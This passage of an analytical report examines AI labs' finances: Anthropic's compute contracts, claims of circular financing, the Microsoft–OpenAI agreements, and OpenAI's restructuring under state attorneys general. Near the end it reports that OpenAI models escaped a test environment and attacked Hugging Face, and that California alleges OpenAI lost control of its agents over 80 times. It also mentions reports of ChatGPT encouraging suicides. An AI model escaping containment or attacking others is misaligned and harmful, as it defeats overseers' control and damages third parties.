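| Cash at year end | 28 | −8 | −116 |
| **Doubling instead of tripling:** revenue | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Cash at year end | 36 | 8 | −108 |

If growth is a year late, the lab runs out of money in the second year, although its revenue triples that year. If it could cancel 30% of its payments from the second year on, it would end that year with $10 billion but be $44 billion short by the end of the third. The right to cancel would give it another year to raise money or resell capacity. Reselling works if the lab has lost customers to rivals, because the rivals need the capacity, but not if demand has fallen across the industry.

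Anthropic is much safer than this invented lab. Besides its $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments, it expected at least $84.6 billion from its listing and a related sale of shares to suppliers, according to Observer. If its revenue and non-compute cash costs stayed at their third-quarter pace, $68 billion and about $19 billion a year, it would have $49 billion a year for compute. That would fall short of its compute commitments by about $21 billion in the year to September 2027 and by about $68 billion a year after that, so its money would last until 2030. If revenue fell by half and non-compute costs stayed the same, the money would last until the first half of 2029.

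This rough calculation assumes that Anthropic signs no new contracts and makes equal payments from late 2027 to 2030, though the actual payments will probably rise over time. It also leaves out payments without a fixed amount. But it shows that one disappointing year would not bankrupt Anthropic under its current contracts. To cover its average payments from late 2027 without using its savings, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $136 billion to $163 billion, depending on how much its other costs grew. That is two to two and a half times the third-quarter pace.

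Amodei's warning was more urgent when he gave it, because Anthropic did not raise most of its cash until the middle of the year. It still applies to future contracts, since a lab that keeps ordering capacity in proportion to the revenue it hopes for will use up any amount of savings if that revenue falls short.

### Is the money circular?

Critics call these arrangements circular financing. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025) compared them to the interdependent deals of the dot-com bubble. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, replied that AI companies have stronger finances and clearer ways to make money, though she thought the concern was reasonable.

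A supplier's investment inflates demand if the customer could not or would not have bought the product without it. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue of $4.59 billion was less than its $7.33 billion compute bill, so at least $2.7 billion of the compute depended on investors' money. Amazon and Google were among the largest investors, so the criticism that suppliers' investments inflated demand is partly justified for that year. In the first half of 2026, revenue was about 1.8 times the compute bill, so Anthropic no longer needed its suppliers' money to pay them.

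Amazon has invested or promised to invest about 30% of what Anthropic is contracted to spend with it, and Google about 35%. Even if Anthropic spent all that money with them, most of the payments would have to come from customers and other investors.

Some of Anthropic's revenue may come from its cloud suppliers, which it describes as customers as well as investors. Microsoft, for example, offers Claude to users of its Copilot assistant. The prospectus does not give the amount of revenue that comes from suppliers. Anthropic's payments due after 2027 depend on revenue it has yet to earn, so its healthy accounts today do not guarantee that it will find buyers for all the capacity it has ordered.

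Broadcom's guarantees are closer to ordinary supplier credit. Manufacturers have long helped customers finance purchases, and this is sound business if the customer can probably pay and the supplier does not hide the risk. Lenders provided $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, which is good evidence that the customer can probably pay. Campbell and Pau nevertheless call the deal risky for Broadcom in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*. If AI demand fell, Broadcom would lose chip orders while having to pay lenders, and the racks it was relying on would sell for less. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom did several such deals in a short time, and the $63 billion deal came within months of the first.

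Competition authorities have looked at the partnerships but have not stopped them. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services, and warned that such deals could make it harder for labs to change suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

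The UK's Competition and Markets Authority declined to open full merger investigations into Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. In September 2024, it decided that Amazon's deal was outside its powers, partly because Anthropic's UK sales were too small. Two months later, it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. The reasoning about UK sales would probably not apply in 2026, because Anthropic is now much larger. The limits on Amazon's votes and ownership would still count against a finding of influence, but they don't restrict a supplier's power to decide who gets scarce chips.

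### Several suppliers as protection

Anthropic's main defence against suppliers exploiting its reliance on them is to spread its work across several makers' chips, using software it built for the purpose. It has also begun a strategy called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the land, power and operations and Anthropic leases the chips itself. According to UA.News, this is meant to reduce its dependence on suppliers that compete with it.

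This gives Anthropic an alternative when it negotiates for new capacity, since Google knows Amazon could take the order. It helps much less with capacity Anthropic has already promised to buy. If Anthropic moved its work from Google to Amazon because of a dispute, it would still owe Google the minimum on top of what it paid Amazon.

Anthropic's suppliers also rely on some of the same companies. The Broadcom leases, Google's cloud contract and the TPUs for 2028 to 2031 together make up just over half of the $782 billion to $807 billion, and all depend on Google's chip designs. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Financial Express lists this among the risks in the prospectus. A disruption there would affect all of Anthropic's suppliers at once.

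An ordinary shortage has a similar effect, and one forced Anthropic to make its expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter. Having several suppliers stops any one of them from overcharging while the others have spare capacity, but it cannot make computing cheap when every supplier is nearly sold out.

Either side can cancel the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. This gives Anthropic flexibility but also a new weakness, because SpaceX owns a competing lab. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as its entire compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX could therefore withdraw a very large part of Anthropic's capacity within three months. Anthropic cannot leave its Broadcom leases when demand falls, but Broadcom cannot cancel them either unless there is a default.

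## Microsoft and OpenAI: a contract renegotiated, 2019 to 2026

Anthropic divides its computing work among several suppliers, whereas OpenAI started with Microsoft as its only cloud provider. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor, resold its models and held an exclusive licence to them. The two companies rewrote their contract as OpenAI grew and found other sources of money.

| | 2019 | 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
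|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment | $1 billion | About $13 billion in total | Becomes a stake of about 27% | Keeps its stake |
| Cloud | Azure only | Azure only | Azure for some products, any cloud for others | Any cloud, but Azure first |
| Revenue share paid to Microsoft | Not published | 20% | 20% until a panel verifies AGI | 20% to 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's licence | Some technology developed before AGI | Exclusive until AGI | Exclusive until AGI, runs to 2032 | Non-exclusive, runs to 2032 |
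| Test for AGI | None published | Ability to earn about $100 billion in profit | Independent panel | No longer needed |

### The AGI clause

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in the for-profit arm of OpenAI, then a small research lab, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Investors could earn profits up to a limit, and anything above it would go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

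OpenAI also planned to license some of its technology to Microsoft, but only what it developed before artificial general intelligence (AGI). If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would end. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but gives no way to measure this, so it would be hard to decide when OpenAI had reached it. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison traces this condition through OpenAI's public statements.

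Microsoft invested much more in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The companies did not publish the amount, but the press reported it as about $10 billion. In its audited annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) puts its total commitment at $13.0 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion.

In return, Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. Microsoft also paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

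The 2023 agreement also contained a financial test for AGI. Willison quotes a report that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. The documents became public in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against both companies.

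If the two figures refer to the same profit limit, Microsoft's share was most of the $100 billion. In that case, OpenAI could not have used the clause against Microsoft until its systems could earn Microsoft almost all the profit the contract allowed. The clause began as protection for the nonprofit, but this test made it a much weaker threat.

### Half of OpenAI's costs

Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion for 2025, which was about half of OpenAI's costs and $4.1 billion more than its entire revenue. OpenAI therefore needed money from investors to cover Microsoft's bill.

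OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft, in Emerson's sense, because it could not have moved half its costs to another supplier within a few months. It also needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company.

Microsoft could not supply all the computing OpenAI wanted, which also weakened its position. According to Ámbito, this strained the relationship, and OpenAI turned to other companies. It joined Oracle and SoftBank in Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project. In the summer of 2025 it also agreed to run services on Google's cloud, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). These deals gave OpenAI other sources of computing, but it still owed Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft kept its rights over OpenAI's technology.

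### The agreement of October 2025

The companies announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025, after almost a year of difficult talks. The agreement accompanied the restructuring that state attorneys general had allowed. Microsoft (2025) described the terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*.

Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion. It would have held 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, more than 14 times what Microsoft had charged it in 2025. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032 and covered models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if a panel verified AGI.

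OpenAI gained more control over where it bought computing because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it take on OpenAI's new computing needs before other suppliers. But OpenAI still had to keep its API products, which let other companies' software use its models, on Azure. Selling API access is one of a lab's main sources of business income. OpenAI could sell API access to US national security customers through any provider, and could offer its other products on any cloud.

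The AGI clause survived in a weaker form. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel would have to verify it. Verification would end the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights, but Microsoft could keep using the models until 2032. The Decoder says the April 2026 amendment replaced rights that lasted only until AGI with a licence to 2032, but Microsoft had already secured that end date in October.

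Microsoft did well out of this round. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors the next day that the company had "roughly 10Xed our investment" (Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call). Microsoft's shares rose about 2% on the announcement, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI needed Microsoft's support for the restructuring and gave it the Azure commitment and a longer licence in return.

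### Amazon's $50 billion

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with Amazon that weakened Microsoft's position. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion as part of the round that OpenAI completed in March, and OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Foley, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents.

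Amazon's investment in OpenAI was almost four times what Microsoft had committed since 2019, and more than the $45 billion OpenAI later expected to burn in 2026. Like Amazon's investments in Anthropic, it was partly circular. OpenAI had agreed to spend $138 billion with Amazon, including the expansion it signed in February, and Amazon's investment would cover about 36% of that.

Amazon could now provide the cash, computing and access to large business customers that OpenAI had got mainly from Microsoft. OpenAI could accept the cash and computing without Microsoft's consent, because Microsoft no longer had the right of first refusal. But the Azure rule for API products restricted OpenAI's access to AWS customers.

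The published October terms leave room for disagreement about Frontier. OpenAI could argue that Frontier was a separate product that any cloud could offer. Microsoft could argue that agents running on AWS were using OpenAI's models there, so this was API access. Neither company published its legal argument, so these positions are inferred from the contract terms. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft feared a breach of the Azure contract and that this led to the renegotiation. According to Foley, Microsoft threatened to dispute the deal but took no legal action.

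An invented example shows why an unclear contract helped OpenAI. Suppose that selling through Amazon would earn OpenAI an extra $30 billion and cost Microsoft $10 billion in lost Azure business. If the contract clearly prohibited those sales, OpenAI would have to buy Microsoft's permission. The sales would add $20 billion in total, so if the companies split that gain equally, each would end up $10 billion better off. OpenAI would pay Microsoft $20 billion, half to cover Microsoft's loss and half as Microsoft's share of the gain.

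If a court is equally likely to side with either company, going to court is worth an average of $15 billion to OpenAI and costs Microsoft an average of $5 billion, before legal fees. Settling is worth $10 billion more to the two companies combined. If they split that equally, OpenAI gains $20 billion and Microsoft breaks even. OpenAI then pays Microsoft $10 billion for permission, half what it would pay if there were no doubt about the contract.

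### The amendment of April 2026

Nadella and Altman reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves. On 27 April, the two companies announced them in the same words, in Microsoft (2026)'s *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* and OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft remains its main cloud partner, and new products come to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.
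- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others too.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue.
- OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Willison reads the last phrase as ending the AGI clause, and Foley agrees. Two months earlier, the companies had said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, called the announcement a "big milestone", according to w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms*.

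A change that attracted less attention is that Microsoft now keeps everything customers pay for OpenAI's models on Azure. This weakens the accounting explanation for the $70 billion run rate reported in September, because by then OpenAI no longer had a share of Azure sales to gross up. Any large adjustment would have had to come from other partners.

### How large is the cap?

Neither company has published the revenue-sharing cap. Palyekar (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, attributes the $38 billion figure to one person with knowledge of the arrangement and notes that Reuters could not verify it. A second story by The Information, *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal*, reports that OpenAI could have owed Microsoft as much as $135 billion under the old terms. Subtracting the $97 billion saving leaves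 $38 billion, so the two stories agree, but they come from the same outlet and may rest on the same source.

The table shows estimates of what OpenAI would pay from 2026 to 2030 with and without a $38 billion cap. The estimates assume that payments count toward the cap from January 2026 and that OpenAI pays 20% of all its revenue. In every row, 2026 revenue is $35 billion.

| What happens to OpenAI | Revenue subject to the old share, $ billion | Payments under October terms, $ billion | Payments under the cap, $ billion |
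|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue meets the July 2026 forecast | 840 | 168 | 38 |
| Revenue reaches $105 billion in 2027, and a panel verifies AGI at the end of that year | 140 | 28 | 38 |
| Revenue stays at $50 billion a year from 2027 | 235 | 47 | 38 |
| Revenue falls to $25 billion a year from 2027 | 135 | 27 | 27 |

OpenAI would reach the cap in 2028 if its forecasts hold, and would then owe Microsoft no further share of its revenue. It would reach the cap even if its annual revenue stayed at its present run rate of $50 billion. If payments from before 2026 also count toward the cap, OpenAI will reach it sooner.

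The table also shows what removing the AGI clause was worth to Microsoft. In the second row, Microsoft receives $10 billion more than it would have under the October terms. It would gain more if the panel verified AGI earlier, and nothing if the panel did so after about the middle of 2028, when payments under the October terms would have passed $38 billion.

### Did Amazon's money buy OpenAI its freedom?

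The order of events suggests that OpenAI's deal with Amazon strengthened its bargaining position with Microsoft. In October 2025, Microsoft kept the API rule and its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. Six months later, after OpenAI had signed with Amazon, Microsoft gave up both and accepted a cap.

OpenAI also got better terms than it had expected before it had Amazon's money. While negotiating the October agreement, it told shareholders that the share of its revenue going to partners would drop to about 8% by the end of the decade, according to The Information's *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners*. The terms announced in October included no such cut. A $38 billion cap is 4.5% of the forecast revenue of $840 billion.

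Microsoft could also give up its exclusive right to serve OpenAI because it did not have enough computing for its existing customers. It was already turning business away, which made exclusivity worth less to it. Two days after the amendment, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that it expected to "remain constrained at least through 2026" (Microsoft (2026)'s April earnings call).

Microsoft could also sell models from Anthropic, another leading lab, in which it had agreed to invest in November 2025. On the same call, Nadella said the number of customers using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on Microsoft's platform had doubled in a quarter. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought the amendment reduced Microsoft's exposure to OpenAI. His colleague Wes Miller thought it would help with regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in, and took it as a sign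 that neither company was still clearly in the lead.

Microsoft's executives presented the deal as giving up exclusivity in return for certainty. Hood called the predictability of the revenue share "a real positive", and Nadella stressed that Microsoft would have royalty-free access to OpenAI's leading models until 2032, a right he said it would "fully plan to exploit". Executives tend to present concessions to investors in the best light, so the numbers are worth checking.

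If OpenAI meets its forecast, the cap costs Microsoft $130 billion through 2030, but Microsoft also stops paying OpenAI for Azure sales of OpenAI's models. Albergotti's figures from April imply that those payments were up to $2 billion a year, or about $9 billion by the end of 2030. If those sales averaged five times their April level, roughly in line with OpenAI's revenue forecast, Microsoft would save about $47 billion. OpenAI would then be $83 billion better off. Microsoft owns about 24% of OpenAI, so its share of that gain would be about $20 billion, reducing its net cost to about $63 billion.

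This concession is large only if OpenAI does extremely well, and in that case Microsoft's shares in OpenAI should gain far more than the concession costs. Even at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion reported by Mint, Microsoft's 24% stake was worth about $204 billion. OpenAI has since lowered the valuation it was seeking, so the stake may now be worth less. If OpenAI's revenue stays flat, the cap costs Microsoft only about $9 billion.

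Microsoft therefore kept most of the financial value, as the second reading holds. A weak legal case, the saving on Azure payments and an interest in a successful OpenAI share sale are more likely reasons for accepting a cap than the certainty its executives emphasize. Certainty about AGI was worth $10 billion in the example above, far less than the possible cost of the cap. Reuters reports that the cap could help OpenAI's pitch to investors, and Microsoft would benefit as a shareholder.

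### Dependence since the amendment

The amendment let OpenAI sell elsewhere but kept its obligation to buy from Microsoft. The April announcement does not mention OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of commercial orders, or about $281 billion. The backlog rose from $627 billion at the end of March to $678 billion at the end of June, which would be hard to explain if OpenAI had cancelled most of its commitment.

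Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI between July and September 2026, as much as OpenAI's entire revenue for the quarter, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft does not publish how much of this came from its share of OpenAI's revenue, but a 20% share would be $2 billion, leaving about $8 billion for computing and other services. OpenAI's costs, including stock-based pay, were about $23.5 billion, so the portion going to Microsoft had fallen from about half in 2025 to roughly 43%. OpenAI is using other suppliers more, but its bill from Microsoft is still growing.

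OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6.0 billion in June. The debt is about two months of purchases, so it is not by itself a sign that OpenAI is struggling to pay.

Microsoft depends on OpenAI more for growth than for survival. Corden (2026) reports an estimate that around 70% of Microsoft's AI business still depends entirely on OpenAI, which fits Microsoft's own figures fairly well. Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, equal to 65% of the $37 billion annualized AI revenue it reported in April. But revenue from OpenAI was only 7% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion that year, and its share rose to 11% in the following quarter.

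If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would lose much of its AI growth and have unused data centres, though during a shortage of computing capacity it could rent many of them to other customers. Microsoft made a net profit of $133.7 billion in the year to June and could absorb the loss. OpenAI would find it much harder to replace a supplier that still accounts for more than two-fifths of its costs.

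## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the state attorneys general

OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to become a conventional company in 2025. Because its parent was a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could also go to court to stop the change. Half of a $40 billion investment depended on finishing the change by about the end of the year.

### Why a charity found it hard to raise money

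OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised about $137 million in cash donations, according to OpenAI (2024). That was far too little to pay for the compute it wanted, so in 2019 it set up the for-profit arm in which Microsoft invested. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit arm and was due any profits above the caps on returns to investors and staff. OpenAI told investors that its mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit.

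OpenAI could offer investors profits only up to a cap, whereas an ordinary share is a claim on a fixed fraction of all future profits. OpenAI's board also owed its loyalty to a charitable mission. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (May 2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that many potential investors had declined for these reasons, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a new structure.

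The letter was advocacy and did not name the investors. The University of Chicago economist Luigi Zingales argued that a cap of 100 times the money invested hardly restricts fundraising, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete. The investors' contracts are better evidence than either argument, and they show that investors cared about the caps.

### What SoftBank's money depended on

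Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company did not change its structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). SoftBank set a much closer deadline in March 2025. The table lists the terms from SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025).

| $ billion | Restructuring finished in time | Restructuring not finished in time |
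|---|---|---|
| First payment, April 2025 | 10 | 10 |
| Second payment, December 2025 | Up to 30 | 10 |
| Total | Up to 40 | 20 |

SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion of the $40 billion to other investors. OpenAI's deadline to restructure was the end of 2025 or, "in certain circumstances", early 2026. Press reports put the money at risk at about $19 billion, while SoftBank's notice put it at $20 billion. Including the 2024 round, $26.6 billion was at stake, twice OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Obsolete describes all of it as money OpenAI might have to pay back, but SoftBank had not yet paid its $20 billion.

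SoftBank's condition was that OpenAI "completes a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". A waterfall is the set of rules for who receives a company's profits, in what order and up to what limit. SoftBank's published terms required OpenAI to change these rules but did not mention control of the company, so the nonprofit could stay in charge.

### Why two states had a say

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. California's attorney general also supervises charities' assets, including those of out-of-state charities that do business in California.

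Opponents asked both officials to use these powers. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. More than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, urged both states to intervene (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). OpenAI replied that the nonprofit's assets were mainly its stakes in the for-profit company. It said the nonprofit had received those stakes at an independently assessed price and had never diverted them to private use.

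### From the first plan to the settlement

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The corporation would issue ordinary shares and run the whole business, while the nonprofit would own some shares and run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

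On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control but kept its plan to remove the profit caps. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, and Jennings' office also says that she and Bonta prompted it. Two days later, Altman said SoftBank still intended to invest up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). SoftBank's condition would lead one to expect this.

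The review also let the attorneys general raise safety concerns. In September they wrote to OpenAI's board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. They called the deaths unacceptable and said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely.

### The reported threat to leave California

The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring (The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). OpenAI replied that it had "no plans to leave" (Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025)). Altman later wrote that he had told Bonta in mid-October that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if Bonta sued. Obsolete treats this as a contradiction, but executives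 could have discussed a move without Altman threatening one.

Leaving California would have been a poor way for OpenAI to escape the review. California's law would still have applied to a charity doing business there, Delaware's review would have continued, and staff who did not want to move could have joined rivals nearby. By the test of Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, a threat to leave that OpenAI would not have carried out should not have improved its bargaining position.

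OpenAI's presence in California still mattered to Bonta, an elected official. His agreement with the company opens with nine clauses of background, six of which concern jobs, taxes or other benefits to the state. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitment to remain in California among the concessions he won. India-West reports, second-hand, that the talks averted a lawsuit his office had been preparing.

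### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025, and California and Delaware announced the next day that they would not object to the restructuring. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The memorandum, published by the California Department of Justice (2025), contains the main terms, and Delaware's list of commitments largely matches them.

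| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Applies only while the foundation keeps a special class of shares, which its board can give up |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security | On other matters they also weigh shareholders' interests |
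| Safety committee | A foundation committee can halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's risk limits | The committee already had this power |
| Separate directors | Within a year, two foundation directors must not sit on the company's board | All the others can sit on both |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself or a headquarters outside the state | Gives time to review, but no veto |
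| Meetings | Senior company staff meet Bonta's office every quarter, and foundation directors meet it twice a year | The memorandum sets no penalty for poor answers |

Even the promise to keep the headquarters in California is subject to the boards' legal duties and the foundation's mission. But the memorandum has some force because neither side can end it alone, a San Francisco court settles disputes, and the foundation must pay for outside experts to review any change on the notice list.

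Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise letters against the restructuring, welcomed the safety terms. But Hedley told Obsolete that the foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors meant much less because the two boards shared all but one member. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee, sat only on the foundation's board. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the result was better than he had expected, partly because the shared directors still owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

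The memorandum also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Altman does not qualify because he is an employee. *Obsolete* reports that three of the other seven directors run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its work. If those ties disqualify them, only four of the eight directors are independent, which is not a majority.

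### What they gave up

The California and Delaware attorneys general allowed OpenAI to remove its caps on investors' profits. In exchange, the foundation received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, and will receive more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold in 15 years.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The table compares what the charity would receive under each structure if the old caps for investors and staff added up to $500 billion, an invented figure. It leaves out the extra shares and a smaller, capped stake that the nonprofit also held.

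| Total profits OpenAI ever pays out | Charity's part with caps | Charity's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new structure is better for the charity if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse if it does extremely well. The extra shares would close only part of the gap in the last row, which is more than $3 trillion. The Information reported that the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a $5 trillion valuation.

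Mowshowitz calls the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. He argues that control was worth 20% to 40% of the company, before counting the profits above the caps. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen valued control at at least $30 billion in October 2024, according to The Markup (2025). That was about a fifth of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation at the time, close to Mowshowitz's lower figure.

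Both estimates value control of OpenAI as if the nonprofit were selling it. OpenAI answered that control was not changing hands, so nobody owed the nonprofit anything for it. This defence fails if the nonprofit's control exists only on paper. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

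The nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him, and he soon returned. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but depended on staff who could leave, and the 2025 agreement did not change that dependence.

### Who had the stronger hand?

The deadline helped the attorneys general because a lawsuit still unresolved at the end of December could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, whether or not they eventually won. Delaware had already spent a year on its review, and a few more months would have done the state little harm.

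However, SoftBank was also under pressure. Its March deal valued OpenAI at $300 billion including the new money, whereas Microsoft's stake implied about $500 billion by October. SoftBank itself paid $22.5 billion in December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. If it had paid only $10 billion, it would have missed the chance to buy shares worth about $21 billion for the remaining $12.5 billion. It might therefore have extended the deadline, although the $500 billion valuation probably assumed that the restructuring would succeed.

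A threat to block the deal was less credible than a threat to delay it, because blocking it would also have hurt the charity that the attorneys general were protecting. The charity's wealth was mostly its stake in OpenAI. If the company's value had fallen by a fifth from $500 billion, the charity's 26% stake would have lost $26 billion, more than the SoftBank money at risk.

SoftBank's condition also helps explain why the states won on control and lost on the caps. OpenAI could let the nonprofit keep control without losing any of SoftBank's money, but keeping the caps would probably have meant failing the condition. The attorneys general could therefore insist on the caps only if they were ready to stop the deal. The deadline weakened OpenAI's bargaining position in general but strengthened it on the caps, which mattered most to investors.

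Lovely's explanation is more political. Legal experts told him that OpenAI should have had to prove that the change would advance its mission. He thinks the attorneys general avoided that fight because they are elected and OpenAI is powerful. The two explanations are compatible, and the public documents do not show why either official accepted the loss of the caps.

### Enforcement since the settlement

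Musk challenged the restructuring in court. In April 2026, OpenAI warned the attorneys general that his lawsuit could undermine its October 2025 agreements with them, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* that on 18 May an advisory jury cleared OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust.

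OpenAI met the deadline for a second foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board in September 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) criticized OpenAI for meeting the minimum requirement but not its intent, since nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

A more serious dispute followed in the autumn, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). California sued both the company and the foundation on 16 November.

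The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

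If the allegations are correct, a year of quarterly meetings did not give Bonta the information he wanted about safety. His lawsuit relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could have used without the October agreement. He has less leverage than in 2025, when withholding his consent put $20 billion at risk. He now has to prove a case against a company that held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September.

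The fines could be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000, though other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost it far more than the fines.

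## Investors' terms in late 2026: OpenAI's funding round and Anthropic's listing

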